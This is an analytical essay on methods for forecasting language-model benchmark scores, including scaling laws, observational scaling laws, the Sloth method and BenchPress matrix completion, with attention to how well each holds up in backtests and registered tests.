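*How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of test data matters. The study used 56,143 results for 51 models from six families on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers. A small neural network predicted each score from the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

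They first held out a random tenth of the results. The typical error was 5 points, and the predictions explained 95% of the variation in scores. These figures are weaker evidence that ability is predictable than they suggest, because the random split made the task easy. When the network had to predict a model's score on a task with two worked examples in the prompt, its training data often included the same model's scores on that task with one and three examples.

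Ye and colleagues then made the test harder by holding out all results for certain combinations of model family and task. For each combination, the network's training data included the family only on other tasks and the task only for other families. In another test, they held out the largest model in a family and predicted its results from all the remaining data.

| Held-out results | Error | Variation explained |
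|---|---|---|
| Random results | 0.050 | 95% |
| Whole combinations of families and tasks | 0.084 | 86% |
| Largest GPT-3 model | 0.131 | 70% |
| Largest PaLM model | 0.271 | 15% |

For the largest PaLM model, the error was more than five times as large as in the random test. The random test also hid differences between methods. A method based on decision trees did as well as the neural network on random results, but on the held-out combinations its error rose to 0.107, compared with 0.084 for the network.

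None of these tests splits the data by date. Holding out the largest model comes closest, because a forecaster usually wants to predict a model larger than any before it, but the network can still learn from models released at the same time or later. A random hold-out makes this problem worse, because the training data then cover every period and reflect whatever new methods developers had found by then. A real forecaster has only the earlier results and is mainly uncertain about what will change.

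### Predicting scores from smaller training runs

Developers have an advantage over outside forecasters because they can train several small models with the same recipe before they train a large one. They can also measure each model's pretraining loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of unseen text. The loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows. Many developers therefore forecast in two steps, with loss in place of general ability. They predict the large model's loss from its compute, then its benchmark score from that loss.

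The second step often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple curve to describe their relation to loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or suddenly jumped.

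Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of the relation and didn't measure how far a forecast would have missed, so their result doesn't mean that 61% of forecasts fail. They also counted a sudden S-shaped jump as irregular, although an S-curve fits it well in hindsight. I think that is reasonable for forecasting, because the jump is hard to predict from the small models on the flat part of the curve.

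The shape of the relationship between loss and score can also depend on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's scores rose and fell irregularly as the loss improved, while another group's followed a clean curve. The two experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. In another comparison, Lourie and colleagues changed only the text on which they measured the loss, and this reversed which of two training datasets appeared to give better results.

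One remedy is to keep the training data fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss had matching abilities, even if they differed in size and design. This helps a developer who controls the data, but it is much less useful for predicting a rival's model, because the rival may not publish the loss or the data.

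How far a forecast extrapolates also affects its accuracy. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a backtest that predicts the performance of the model with the most training compute in a set from models with less. Forecasts were useful when the smaller models came within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute, and became unreliable when only smaller ones than that were available. If the compute of leading models doubles every nine months, a hundredfold increase takes about five years. But the result concerns one set of models on one benchmark, and few developers keep the same training recipe for five years.

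Training recipes go out of date faster on some benchmarks than on others. Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score that a model with 13 billion parameters could reach at the start and end of their data, which run from 2022 to 2026. The estimate rose from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro and from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5. On MATH Lvl 5, an early curve based on size alone would therefore have been almost useless for predicting the scores of later models.

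They also checked their earlier curves against about 2,400 additional models, some released a year after the leaderboard closed in March 2025. The curves, which mark the 98th percentile, were still above the best new scores on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were on MATH Lvl 5. This test covers a longer period than the one by Pimpale and colleagues, but it is weaker because a curve that is far too high would also pass.

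### Backtests of combined ability measures

The principal component stops being useful once models approach the top of all the benchmarks in it. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind addressed this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining old and new benchmarks on one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. This is the second equation of the two-step forecast in a different notation, with e = α and f = −αD, but the fit estimates the abilities of all models and the difficulties of all benchmarks together. A model doesn't need to have taken every test, as long as enough models overlap.

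The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In a backtest, the researchers fitted a straight line to the frontier as it stood at the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. They chose that date to make the test hard, because it was just before reasoning models appeared, and every model that set a new record afterwards was a reasoning model. The line did fairly well, slightly underestimating the progress that followed.

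However, a small error in forecasting ability can produce a large error in a benchmark score. If the forecast of C is too low, the forecast logit of the score is too low by α times the error. Suppose this difference is 0.4. A benchmark forecast at 50% would then end at 60%, while one forecast at 90% would end at 93%. The same forecast of ability can therefore look accurate on a nearly solved benchmark and poor on one where models are improving fastest.

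The conversion adds its own error, because models with the same overall ability have different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, the fitted equation gives too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is especially good at programming. This is a problem for forecasting record scores, because an equation fitted to all models predicts the score of a typical model with a given overall ability, while the record on a programming benchmark is likely to belong to a model that is unusually good at programming.

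The researchers also tested whether their scale could predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for a line based only on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. But they chose the held-out models at random, so this test, like the random one on BIG-bench, is weak evidence of how well the line would predict models that come out later.

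They mention that a forecast of ability could be converted into forecasts for individual benchmarks, particularly those with few results, but they didn't test this. They suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better when models have very different strengths.

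## Scaling laws estimated across model families

A single ability scale can't represent differences such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's particular strength in programming. Ruan and colleagues give each model several ability scores instead of one and use them to predict its score on a harder test. They call this relation an observational scaling law because they estimate it from existing models rather than training their own.

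The main benefit of estimating scaling laws across model families is that pooling them gives more models to fit. A family is a set of models that one developer trains with roughly the same recipe at different sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Most open families have only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve. When Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to single families, they usually needed at least five models. Even then, the forecasts from each of the two families they tried were accurate on one task and poor on another.

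### From a table of scores to a forecast

The method starts with a table of benchmark scores, which Ruan and colleagues collected for 77 base models (models that have had only their initial training) from 21 families. The eight benchmarks were MMLU (exam questions), ARC-C (school science), HellaSwag (completing a description), Winogrande and the multilingual XWinograd (working out what a pronoun refers to), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs). Less than 1% of the scores were missing, and the researchers estimated those from the rest.

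They then extracted three principal components from the benchmark scores b:

Sₖ = γₖ₁b₁ + γₖ₂b₂ + … + γₖ₈b₈

The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the three together for about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflects programming. The 97% describes how well the three components summarise the eight input scores, not how well they predict any other test.

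The next step connects the components to the score y on the target benchmark:

logit(y) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The coefficients β and α are the same for every family. The method thus assumes that two models with the same three abilities will score the same on the target, no matter who trained them or how much compute they took. (A further parameter lets the curve level off above zero, but it made no difference in most of the fits.)

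The last step relates each ability to training compute C, separately for each family f:

Sₖ = θₖ,f · log C + νₖ,f

Here θ is how fast the ability grows with compute, and ν is the family's starting level. Substituting this into the previous equation gives logit(y) = w · log C + b for a single family, which is the usual S-curve in compute. So under this law, families can differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but ability turns into scores the same way for all of them.

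The compute step works well for the first component, where a straight line explains more than 90% of the variation within each comparable family. It is much less reliable for the others. For the second component, the line explains 97% of the variation among Llama 2 models, 8% among Qwen1.5 models and none among Falcon models. Using a different analysis, *AI Cartography* (2026) similarly reports that general ability rises strongly with model size, while benchmark-specific abilities rise unevenly or hardly at all. It warns that some apparent scaling laws may reflect the choice of benchmarks and models.

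The components also need not be real abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the method as setting a model's abilities equal to the first three components of the table. When Ruan and colleagues split the table by another technique, they got different components, one of which looked like language understanding. Whether the components are real abilities matters for interpretation but not for the forecast, because any three independent mixtures of the same components produce the same fitted curve.

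### Equivalent compute

The sum β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α is hard to interpret, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into compute. They ask how much compute a model from a reference family, usually Llama 2, would need in order to match the model in question. If P is the sum and the reference family follows P = w · log C + b, the equivalent compute C̄ is given by

log C̄ = (P − b) / w

Their published formula for GSM8K shows how this works. It applies when a model answers directly, without writing out its reasoning, and it leaves GSM8K out of the inputs:

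logit(y) = 1.53 MMLU + 1.30 ARC-C + 1.22 HellaSwag + 0.75 Winogrande + 0.16 TruthfulQA + 0.13 XWinograd + 1.92 HumanEval − 5.97

The same quantity in Llama 2 units is 1.09 · log₁₀ C̄ − 4.77, with C̄ in units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Applying both formulas to the scores Ruan and colleagues list gives these results.

| Model | Actual compute (10²¹ operations) | Forecast GSM8K score | Llama 2 equivalent (10²¹ operations) |
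|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 840 | 17% | about 850 |
| BLOOM 176B | 387 | 5% | about 44 |
| Phi-2 | 23 | 15% | about 600 |

The compute estimated for Llama 2 70B is close to what it actually used, as expected, because Llama 2 is the reference family. BLOOM used almost nine times as much compute as a Llama 2 model of the same predicted ability would have needed, and Phi-2 used less than a twentieth as much. A curve based on raw compute would rank BLOOM far above Phi-2 and badly mispredict both. However, the comparison overstates Phi-2's efficiency because its developers trained it partly on text written by other models, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to produce that text.

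A model's equivalent compute also depends on the target, so it expresses one forecast rather than a fixed property of the model. Phi-2's figure becomes about 270 with the published formula for two-digit multiplication and about 1,100 with the one for BBH.

### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

To test the law, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. They chose four BIG-bench tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that models seemed to go suddenly from failure to success at a certain size. A steep S-curve can look like a jump when it is drawn from a handful of models. Ruan and colleagues had dozens, so they could see the curve and could often predict from the weaker models where it would start to climb.

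They also predicted GSM8K scores for three ways of answering: directly, after written reasoning (chain of thought), and by a vote among five such answers. The errors below are root mean squared errors, converted from the squared errors they report. Scores on some tasks are adjusted for guessing.

| Target | Error from three components (points) | Error from raw compute (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 5 | 11 |
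| Questions in Persian | 4 | 10 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13 | 27 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 11 | 33 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 3 | 6 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 7 | 19 |
| GSM8K, vote among five | 7 | 19 |

The components do better on every row, often by a factor of two or three. But the comparison favours them because they require a finished model, as in the previous section, while a developer can know a model's compute before training it.

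Ruan and colleagues also made some of their choices after seeing the results. They chose three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most experiments. On three-digit subtraction, the error was 60 points with one or two components and 22 points with four. The published formula for this task puts most of its weight on XWinograd, the multilingual pronoun test, which has no obvious connection to subtraction. Such a relation could easily fail on models with different training data.

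For the two arithmetic tasks, they also lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the inputs. They explain that the usual limit made the task trivial because too many of the weaker models were already close to perfect. With that limit, though, raw compute predicted three-digit subtraction better than the components did, with an error of about 5 points compared to 18.

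The law clearly failed on one further task, converting text into phonetic symbols. Its error was 31 points, about the same as that of a curve based only on the number of parameters. A curve based only on compute had an error of 65 points. Ruan and colleagues suggest that none of the input benchmarks covers this skill well.

By contrast, raw compute predicted overall BBH performance reasonably well, possibly because averaging over many tasks cancels out task-specific variation. The extra components may therefore matter most for predicting narrow targets.

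In the best-known result, Ruan and colleagues repeated the procedure for models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4, and predicted their scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model has to act over many steps. They held out the top tenth of the models on each. The error was 1.5 points on AgentBench, where the held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2, and 6 points on AgentBoard, where only GPT-4 was held out. They couldn't compare these predictions with ones based on raw compute, because the developers hadn't published how much compute they used.

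These forecasts are impressive for models that scored at least 10 points above those used for fitting, but they cover very few models. When Ruan and colleagues held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the scaling law somewhat underestimated the strongest ones. The formulas give HumanEval a large weight, so GPT-4's high agent scores partly follow from its programming skill.

### The registered test of 2024

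Ruan and colleagues included their fitted formulas in the first version of the paper, published in May 2024, and promised to check them on new models after four months. The check covered 20 models released by 1 September, including Qwen2 72B, DeepSeek V2 and Llama 3.1 405B, which has more than twice as many parameters as the largest model in the original set.

| Target | Error from three components (points) | Error from raw compute (points) |
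|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 6 | 11 |
| Questions in Persian | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 5 | 9 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 8 | 21 |
| GSM8K, vote among five | 8 | 21 |

None of the seven formulas failed outright, and all predicted better than raw compute did. The error was larger than in the first test on five of the seven targets, and it almost doubled on direct GSM8K answers. Ruan and colleagues call those predictions "a bit off". The error fell slightly on the two arithmetic tasks. These errors may include the 30 models from the first test as well as the newer ones. If so, the errors on the newer models alone differ more from the first test than the table shows.

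This is better evidence than the first test, because nobody could choose the number of components or the compute limit after seeing the new models' results. One minor weakness is that Ruan and colleagues corrected an error in July 2024, between publication and the check. The correction slightly changed their results, so the formulas in the later version may not be exactly those of May. They had also registered formulas for AgentBench and AgentBoard but reported no new results for them. The GPT-4 forecasts still rest on the few original models.

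The test was also conditional on each new model's scores on the input benchmarks, which Ruan and colleagues used to predict its score on the target. They showed that the relation between the benchmarks lasted for at least four months and extended to a much larger model. The test did not require them to forecast in May how capable the models of September would be.

At the same time, Ruan and colleagues tried the method on newer and harder benchmarks from the second Open LLM Leaderboard. The errors were about 3 points on GPQA and 5 on the hardest MATH problems, compared with 5 and 11 when predicting from raw compute. These were backtests, not registered forecasts. The researchers fitted new curves, chose a separate compute limit for each benchmark, and left out benchmarks on which open models still did poorly.

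### Why the law has no dates

An observational scaling law predicts the score of a model with a given ability, but not when such a model will exist, because it contains no date. For example, in the GSM8K formula, the forecast for direct answers reaches 50% when 1.09 · log₁₀ C̄ equals 4.77. This corresponds to an equivalent compute of about 24,000 units, or 28 times that of Llama 2 70B.

To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to assume how fast equivalent compute will grow. Growing by a factor of 28 takes nearly five doublings, or about 3.6 years if equivalent compute doubles every nine months and 2.4 years if it doubles every six. The assumed growth rate has to include both better training methods and larger training runs, because both raise equivalent compute. Even a perfect law for converting ability into scores would not reduce the uncertainty about this rate.

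The two-step forecasts in the previous section start from a release date and predict a future model's ability by extending a straight line through the abilities of past frontier models. Their accuracy therefore depends on both that line and the scaling law, but the registered test of 2024 checked only the scaling law.

### Forecasting models that nobody has trained

A developer with a planned model has a narrower version of this problem. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, point out that Ruan and colleagues predict the scores of a model that already exists, and they try to predict those of one that doesn't. Their method also assumes a few underlying skills, but it calculates each skill from the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t (pieces of text):

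skillₖ = αₖ,f + βₖ₁ log s + βₖ₂ log t + βₖ₃ (log s · log t)

Only the starting level α differs between families, and all families share the slopes β. This is a stronger assumption than that of Ruan and colleagues, who also let the slope vary by family, but it means that a single small model is enough to place a new family on the scale. Because parameters and tokens enter separately, two models with the same compute can differ. In the fits, reasoning depended mainly on the number of parameters, while knowledge depended strongly on both parameters and tokens.

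Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 model families. For each test family, they gave the method only the smallest model's results and predicted those of the larger models. The average error was often lower than that of the alternatives, which included a version of Ruan and colleagues' method that predicts the components from compute. They also predicted Llama 3 70B's performance on HumanEval without using any results from that model, and they describe the accuracy of this prediction as decent.

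However, they held out model families rather than time periods, so the test has the same weakness as the splits in the previous section that ignore time. An outside forecaster also has to guess how large the next model will be, how much text it will be trained on and how efficient its training recipe will be. Maia Polo and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs at least one model from the same family. This makes records harder to forecast, because the first model of a new family often sets them.

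The most accurate version of their method uses a small neural network to learn the shape of each benchmark's curve. They acknowledge that such a curve may extrapolate badly to models very different from those in the data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) drops fixed curves altogether, on the grounds that no single kind of curve fits every task. Its neural network predicts a model's later accuracy from the model's earlier accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. The average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves. The method is useful for someone monitoring a training run, but outsiders don't have these measurements for most leading models.

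### Saturated inputs, leaked tests and reasoning models

All these methods need input benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones. Ruan and colleagues show that no single benchmark does this over the whole range, since large models get similar scores on HellaSwag and small models score near chance on MMLU. Their first principal component separates models over at least five orders of magnitude of compute because the harder benchmarks still distinguish models when scores on the easier ones saturate. In their data, though, GPT-4 already scores 86% on MMLU, 95% on HellaSwag and 96% on ARC-C.

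Their AgentBench formula predicts 62% for any model with perfect scores on all seven inputs. Two such models get the same forecast even if one is far better at acting over many steps. A forecaster can switch to harder inputs, but then has to refit the law using models with scores on both the new inputs and the target test.

A different problem arises when benchmark questions leak into a model's training data, which raises its score without a matching gain in ability. Ruan and colleagues do not adjust for this. Suppose a leak raised Llama 2 70B's HumanEval score by 20 points. The forecast for direct answers on GSM8K would rise from 17% to 23%, although the model had not improved at mathematics. If the GSM8K questions had leaked instead, the forecast would be too low.

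When developers train on material resembling both the input and target benchmarks, scores on both can rise together and make the law look more accurate than it is. Zhang and colleagues cite Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that training on test tasks can make scores appear more predictable while making the effect of scale harder to separate from that of time. Newer models have usually had more of this training, so a law fitted to older models may not hold for them.

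Reasoning models are harder to forecast because the same basic ability can produce very different scores. On a smaller scale, the published GSM8K formulas predict that Llama 2 70B will score 17% when it answers directly and 60% when it writes out its reasoning first. Ruan and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each method of answering, which works if weaker models have already been tested with the new method. A forecaster in early 2024 had no results from models trained to reason at length and so couldn't have fitted a curve for them.

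The paper's limitations section lists extending the method to heavier computation at answer time as future work. The registered test couldn't show whether the method works in that setting, because it ended before OpenAI released o1.

Finally, the method needs an almost complete table of scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the tables Ruan and colleagues released are missing less than 5% of their entries, while their own table is mostly empty. To run the method on it, they had to either keep only the eight best-covered benchmarks and fill the remaining gaps, or fill in the whole table first. With the first option, a model's results on any other benchmark have no direct effect on its forecast, even if that benchmark closely resembles the target.

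## Inferring a model's missing scores from its other results

Matrix completion can use whatever scores a model has. It arranges results in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and estimates the empty cells from the filled ones. Recommendation systems use the same technique to predict how someone would rate a film from that person's other ratings and everyone else's. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a version for benchmark scores called BenchPress.

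On Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table, BenchPress had a median error of 4.63 percentage points on hidden scores. The observational scaling law of Ruan and colleagues had an error of 5.94 points with the eight best-covered benchmarks as inputs, and 12.17 points when Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the whole table first. They say the scaling law is better suited to predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the data.

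### The table of published scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with a few recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They read the announcements and technical reports for each, added every other model those documents mentioned, and repeated the process until no new models turned up. They then filled some gaps from public leaderboards. This gave them 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score.

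They merged near-duplicate versions of a model or benchmark, because otherwise BenchPress could predict one version's score by copying the other's. They also dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than eight. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the table. The cut-offs moderately affect accuracy. The median error is 4.92 points without them and 3.83 with stricter cut-offs than those used.

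The scores come from many sources that tested models in different ways. A model's score can rise or fall by 1 to 3 points between runs, and a different harness can change it by more than 5. Part of BenchPress's error therefore comes from disagreement between measurements, which no method could predict.

The gaps in the table of scores aren't random. Popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, and a developer can leave a poor result out of an announcement. Every test of BenchPress hides a published score and checks the estimate against it. The empty cells may be harder to predict, and nobody can check the estimates for them.

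### Offsets and factors

BenchPress first converts percentages into logits. It then rescales each benchmark so that the known values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a given model and benchmark, the estimate on this scale is

estimate = g + (a − g) + (c − g) + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

- g is the average of all known values in the table.
- a is the model's own average, so a − g is the model's offset. It is positive for a strong model.
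- c is the benchmark's average, so c − g is the benchmark's offset. It is positive for an easy benchmark.
- u₁ and u₂ belong to the model, and v₁ and v₂ to the benchmark. Their products correct the estimate for models that are unusually good or bad at certain kinds of test.

After the rescaling, every benchmark's average is 0. BenchPress restores each benchmark's real level and spread at the end by reversing the rescaling. To find the u's and v's, a computer starts from random values, finds the best u's for the current v's, then the best v's for those u's, and repeats until they settle. A penalty on large values keeps the corrections small.

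A small invented table shows what the corrections do. It skips the rescaling to keep the numbers simple, and gives the logits in brackets.

| | Programming test 1 | Maths test | Programming test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% (1) | 50% (0) | 50% (0) |
| Model B | 50% (0) | 73% (1) | 27% (−1) |
| Model C | 73% (1) | 27% (−1) | ? |

With offsets alone, the best guess for C's missing score assumes that its logit drops on the last test by as much as the other models' average does. A and B average a logit of 0.5 on the first two tests and −0.5 on the last, a drop of 1. C averages 0 on the first two, so its estimated logit on the last is −1, or a score of 27%.

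This ignores C's strength in programming, which one factor can represent. Each test gets a number v for how much it rewards programming (+1, −1 and +1), and each model gets a number u for how far its strengths lean towards programming (0.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 1 for C). The model offsets are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the last test's offset is −1, and the other test offsets are 0. These numbers reproduce all eight known scores. For C on the maths test, for example, they give 0 + 0 + 1 × (−1) = −1. For the missing score they give 0 − 1 + 1 × 1 = 0, or 50%.

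The perfect fit is no evidence that 50% is right. The offsets and the one factor together have eight numbers that can vary freely, as many as there are known scores, so they could fit almost any eight scores perfectly. The penalty reduces this overfitting, and in the example it would pull the estimate back from 50% towards 27%.

### Why two factors

In the real table, each additional factor adds 217 numbers to estimate, one for every model and one for every benchmark, and there are only 2,604 scores to estimate them from. Using too few factors misses real differences between models, while using too many fits noise in the scores.

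Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried different numbers of factors with Soft-Impute, a standard matrix completion method, and two factors gave the lowest error on hidden scores. They therefore describe the table as effectively rank 2. In a stricter test, they removed the newest 17 models and predicted each one's remaining scores from two-thirds of its own scores and the older models' scores. Two factors still did best in logits, but one, two and three factors did about equally well in raw scores.

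They also looked at parts of the table with no gaps and measured how much of the variation among models the leading factors explain.

| Benchmarks | Models | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Two factors explain more than 90% of the variation in every case, but these blocks are very small. Once the averages are subtracted, five factors are always enough to explain all the variation among six models, and four are always enough for four benchmarks. The figures clearly show that one factor dominates, but they are much weaker evidence on whether two are enough for 133 benchmarks.

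The dominant factor is general ability, much like the first principal component in earlier studies. All 133 benchmarks contribute to it in the same direction. The other factor separates benchmarks of programming and long documents from those of competition mathematics and web search, and it doesn't rank models by strength.

Some other tables of scores need more than two factors. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, found that explaining 90% of the variation takes two principal components for the 57 subjects of MMLU, six for 56 text-embedding tasks, and eight for 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards. He also used an early version of the BenchPress data, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, and judged that too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations between benchmarks well. So the published scores may support only two factors even if models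 differ in more ways. Zeng and Papailiopoulos expect that a third factor could emerge as their table grows.

### Accuracy on hidden scores

For the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores at random and predicted them from everything else. They repeated this 30 times, making about 20,000 predictions in all, and compared BenchPress with many alternatives.

| Method | Median error (points) | Hidden scores it could predict |
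|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's average | 10.04 | 100% |
| Model's average standing | 8.19 | 100% |
| Soft-Impute with two factors | 5.10 | 100% |
| Regression on similar benchmarks | 4.69 | 79% |
| BenchPress | 4.63 | 100% |

BenchPress has less than half the error of predicting the benchmark's average score. Its main advantage over the regression is that it predicts every missing score. The regression estimates a score from up to seven related benchmarks and gives no estimate if too few models have taken both tests. Smola likewise found that matrix completion was not significantly more accurate than a linear formula based on the correlations between benchmarks. Accuracy seems to depend more on these correlations than on the method of using them.

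Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeated the test on three other tables. On scores from HELM, a public leaderboard run under common rules, BenchPress had a median error of 2.87 points, compared with 4.12 for predicting the benchmark's median score. On Every Eval Ever, a larger shared collection of results, the errors were 2.89 and 7.00. On an August 2026 update of their own table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress's error was 4.43. These results make it unlikely that the method works only on one table, but the people who built the method ran the tests. Smola, working independently with some of the same data, tested a different predictor.

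The best-known figure is lower, a median error of 3.93 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos got it by predicting a model's other scores from five benchmarks, chosen to be as informative as possible together: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). With a set of cheaper tests, the median error was 4.55 points.

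The median error of 3.93 is too favorable for two reasons. First, the test counts the scores given to BenchPress as predictions with zero error. A model in the table has 31 scores on average, so five given scores can make up about a sixth of the total, and the median error over the scores BenchPress had to predict is higher. Second, Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks for how well they worked on this table, and warn that the same set may not be best for another.

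A rough estimate can be enough to tell which of two models is better. When two models were at least 5 points apart on a benchmark, the completed table ordered them correctly 92.1% of the time. But it identified only 72.4% of the models that belonged in a benchmark's top tenth, even though some of the scores it ranked were real rather than estimated. The estimates are least dependable at the very top of the ranking, which is the part that matters for the frontier score.

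### What the median hides

The median error is 4.63 points, but large misses are common enough to matter. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's prediction intervals have to be about 27 points wide to contain 90% of the hidden scores. An interval of that width centred on 80% would run from roughly 66% to 94%.

The task looks harder under a measure that gives large misses more weight. In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called MatrixFormer on artificial tables and tested it on several kinds of real ones, including the early BenchPress data. They held out whole models, revealed each model's scores on up to 15 selected benchmarks, and predicted the rest. They measured root mean squared error in standard deviations, so one unit is the typical spread of models on a benchmark.

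MatrixFormer had an error of 0.907. The linear formula from Smola's study had an error of 1.179, close to that of predicting each benchmark's average. MatrixFormer's error was therefore only about a quarter lower than that of a crude guess, whereas BenchPress cuts the median error by more than half.

These results are compatible. Saha and colleagues used an older and smaller table, and they tested neither BenchPress's predictor nor its way of hiding scores. Their table was also two-thirds empty, so selecting 15 benchmarks often yielded far fewer than 15 scores per model. Their study shows how much results can depend on the choice of measure and on gaps in the data. On the complete table of MMLU subjects, both methods had errors below 0.3.

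A single score can ruin a prediction, as one case in their study shows. In a table pooled from several leaderboards, the method for choosing benchmarks picked one on which only two of the other models had scores. One held-out model scored 15 standard deviations above those two. The linear formula treated this as a sign of enormous ability, and its error for the whole group of held-out models rose to 1.41, compared with 0.72 for MatrixFormer. The median error over all the predictions would hardly have changed.

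### Which scores are hard to predict

Errors vary about fortyfold between models, so it would help to know in advance which predictions to trust. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible explanations, either by checking whether a feature of the model or benchmark was associated with larger errors or by removing part of the data and checking whether the error rose.

On the benchmark side, predictions were worse when:

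- models' scores were widely spread out;
- few models had taken the test;
- no other benchmark had a correlation of at least 0.85 with it.

Removing all other benchmarks on the same topic made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the inferred scores. A model's score on a mathematics test can be inferred without other mathematics tests in the table, as long as the table includes some benchmark whose scores rise and fall with that test's scores.

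Predictions were worse for weaker models, models without training in long reasoning, and models with few known scores. They were also worse when no other model had a similar pattern of strengths. Removing a developer's other models had no clear effect. These patterns come from one table, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that most are associations, not proven causes.

A typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match, but these high correlations also call for some caution because many pairs of benchmarks have very few models in common. GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and WideSearch, a test of web research, have a correlation of 0.99 based on only five models, all at the frontier. Among five such models, the strongest overall tends to lead on everything, so nearly any two benchmarks look closely related.

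The benchmarks people most want forecasts for tend to be recent and difficult, with few published results, so BenchPress has the least data in those columns.

### How BenchPress builds its intervals

Because errors vary so much, BenchPress gives each prediction its own interval. It starts with a second, smaller model that estimates how large the error is likely to be. This model looks at two kinds of evidence: how much BenchPress and other prediction methods disagree about the score, and how well the table supports it, for example through the number of known scores and the closest matching model. If r is the estimated size of the error, the interval is

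prediction ± q · r

Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculate the factor q from other hidden scores. For each score, they divide the actual error by the estimated error, and q is the value that 90% of these ratios stay below. If q is 3, a prediction of 60% with an estimated error of 2 points gets an interval from 54% to 66%, while one with an estimated error of 6 points gets an interval from 42% to 78%.

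The estimated errors help identify the more accurate predictions. The fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated errors had a median error of only 1.83 points. The estimates do less to narrow the 90% intervals, which were 27.0 points wide using both kinds of evidence and 27.4 using disagreement alone.

More data on a benchmark also narrows the intervals. In a separate experiment, Zeng and Papailiopoulos increased the number of known scores on a benchmark from five to 20, and the width of a typical 80% interval fell from 32 to 23 points. The intervals still contained close to 80% of the hidden scores.

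This reliability depends on new scores behaving like the hidden ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calibrated the main intervals on randomly hidden scores, so the scores of a new kind of model could fall outside the 90% intervals much more than 10% of the time.

### Newly released models

The test closest to forecasting covers 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November. For each one, Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only the scores of older models and a few of the target model's own, chosen at random, and predicted the rest of the target's scores.

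| Scores revealed | Median error (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

BenchPress can't use data from later models in this test, but its predictions from five scores are still fairly close. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the models by release date and number of published scores before they looked at any errors, so they didn't select models for their low errors.

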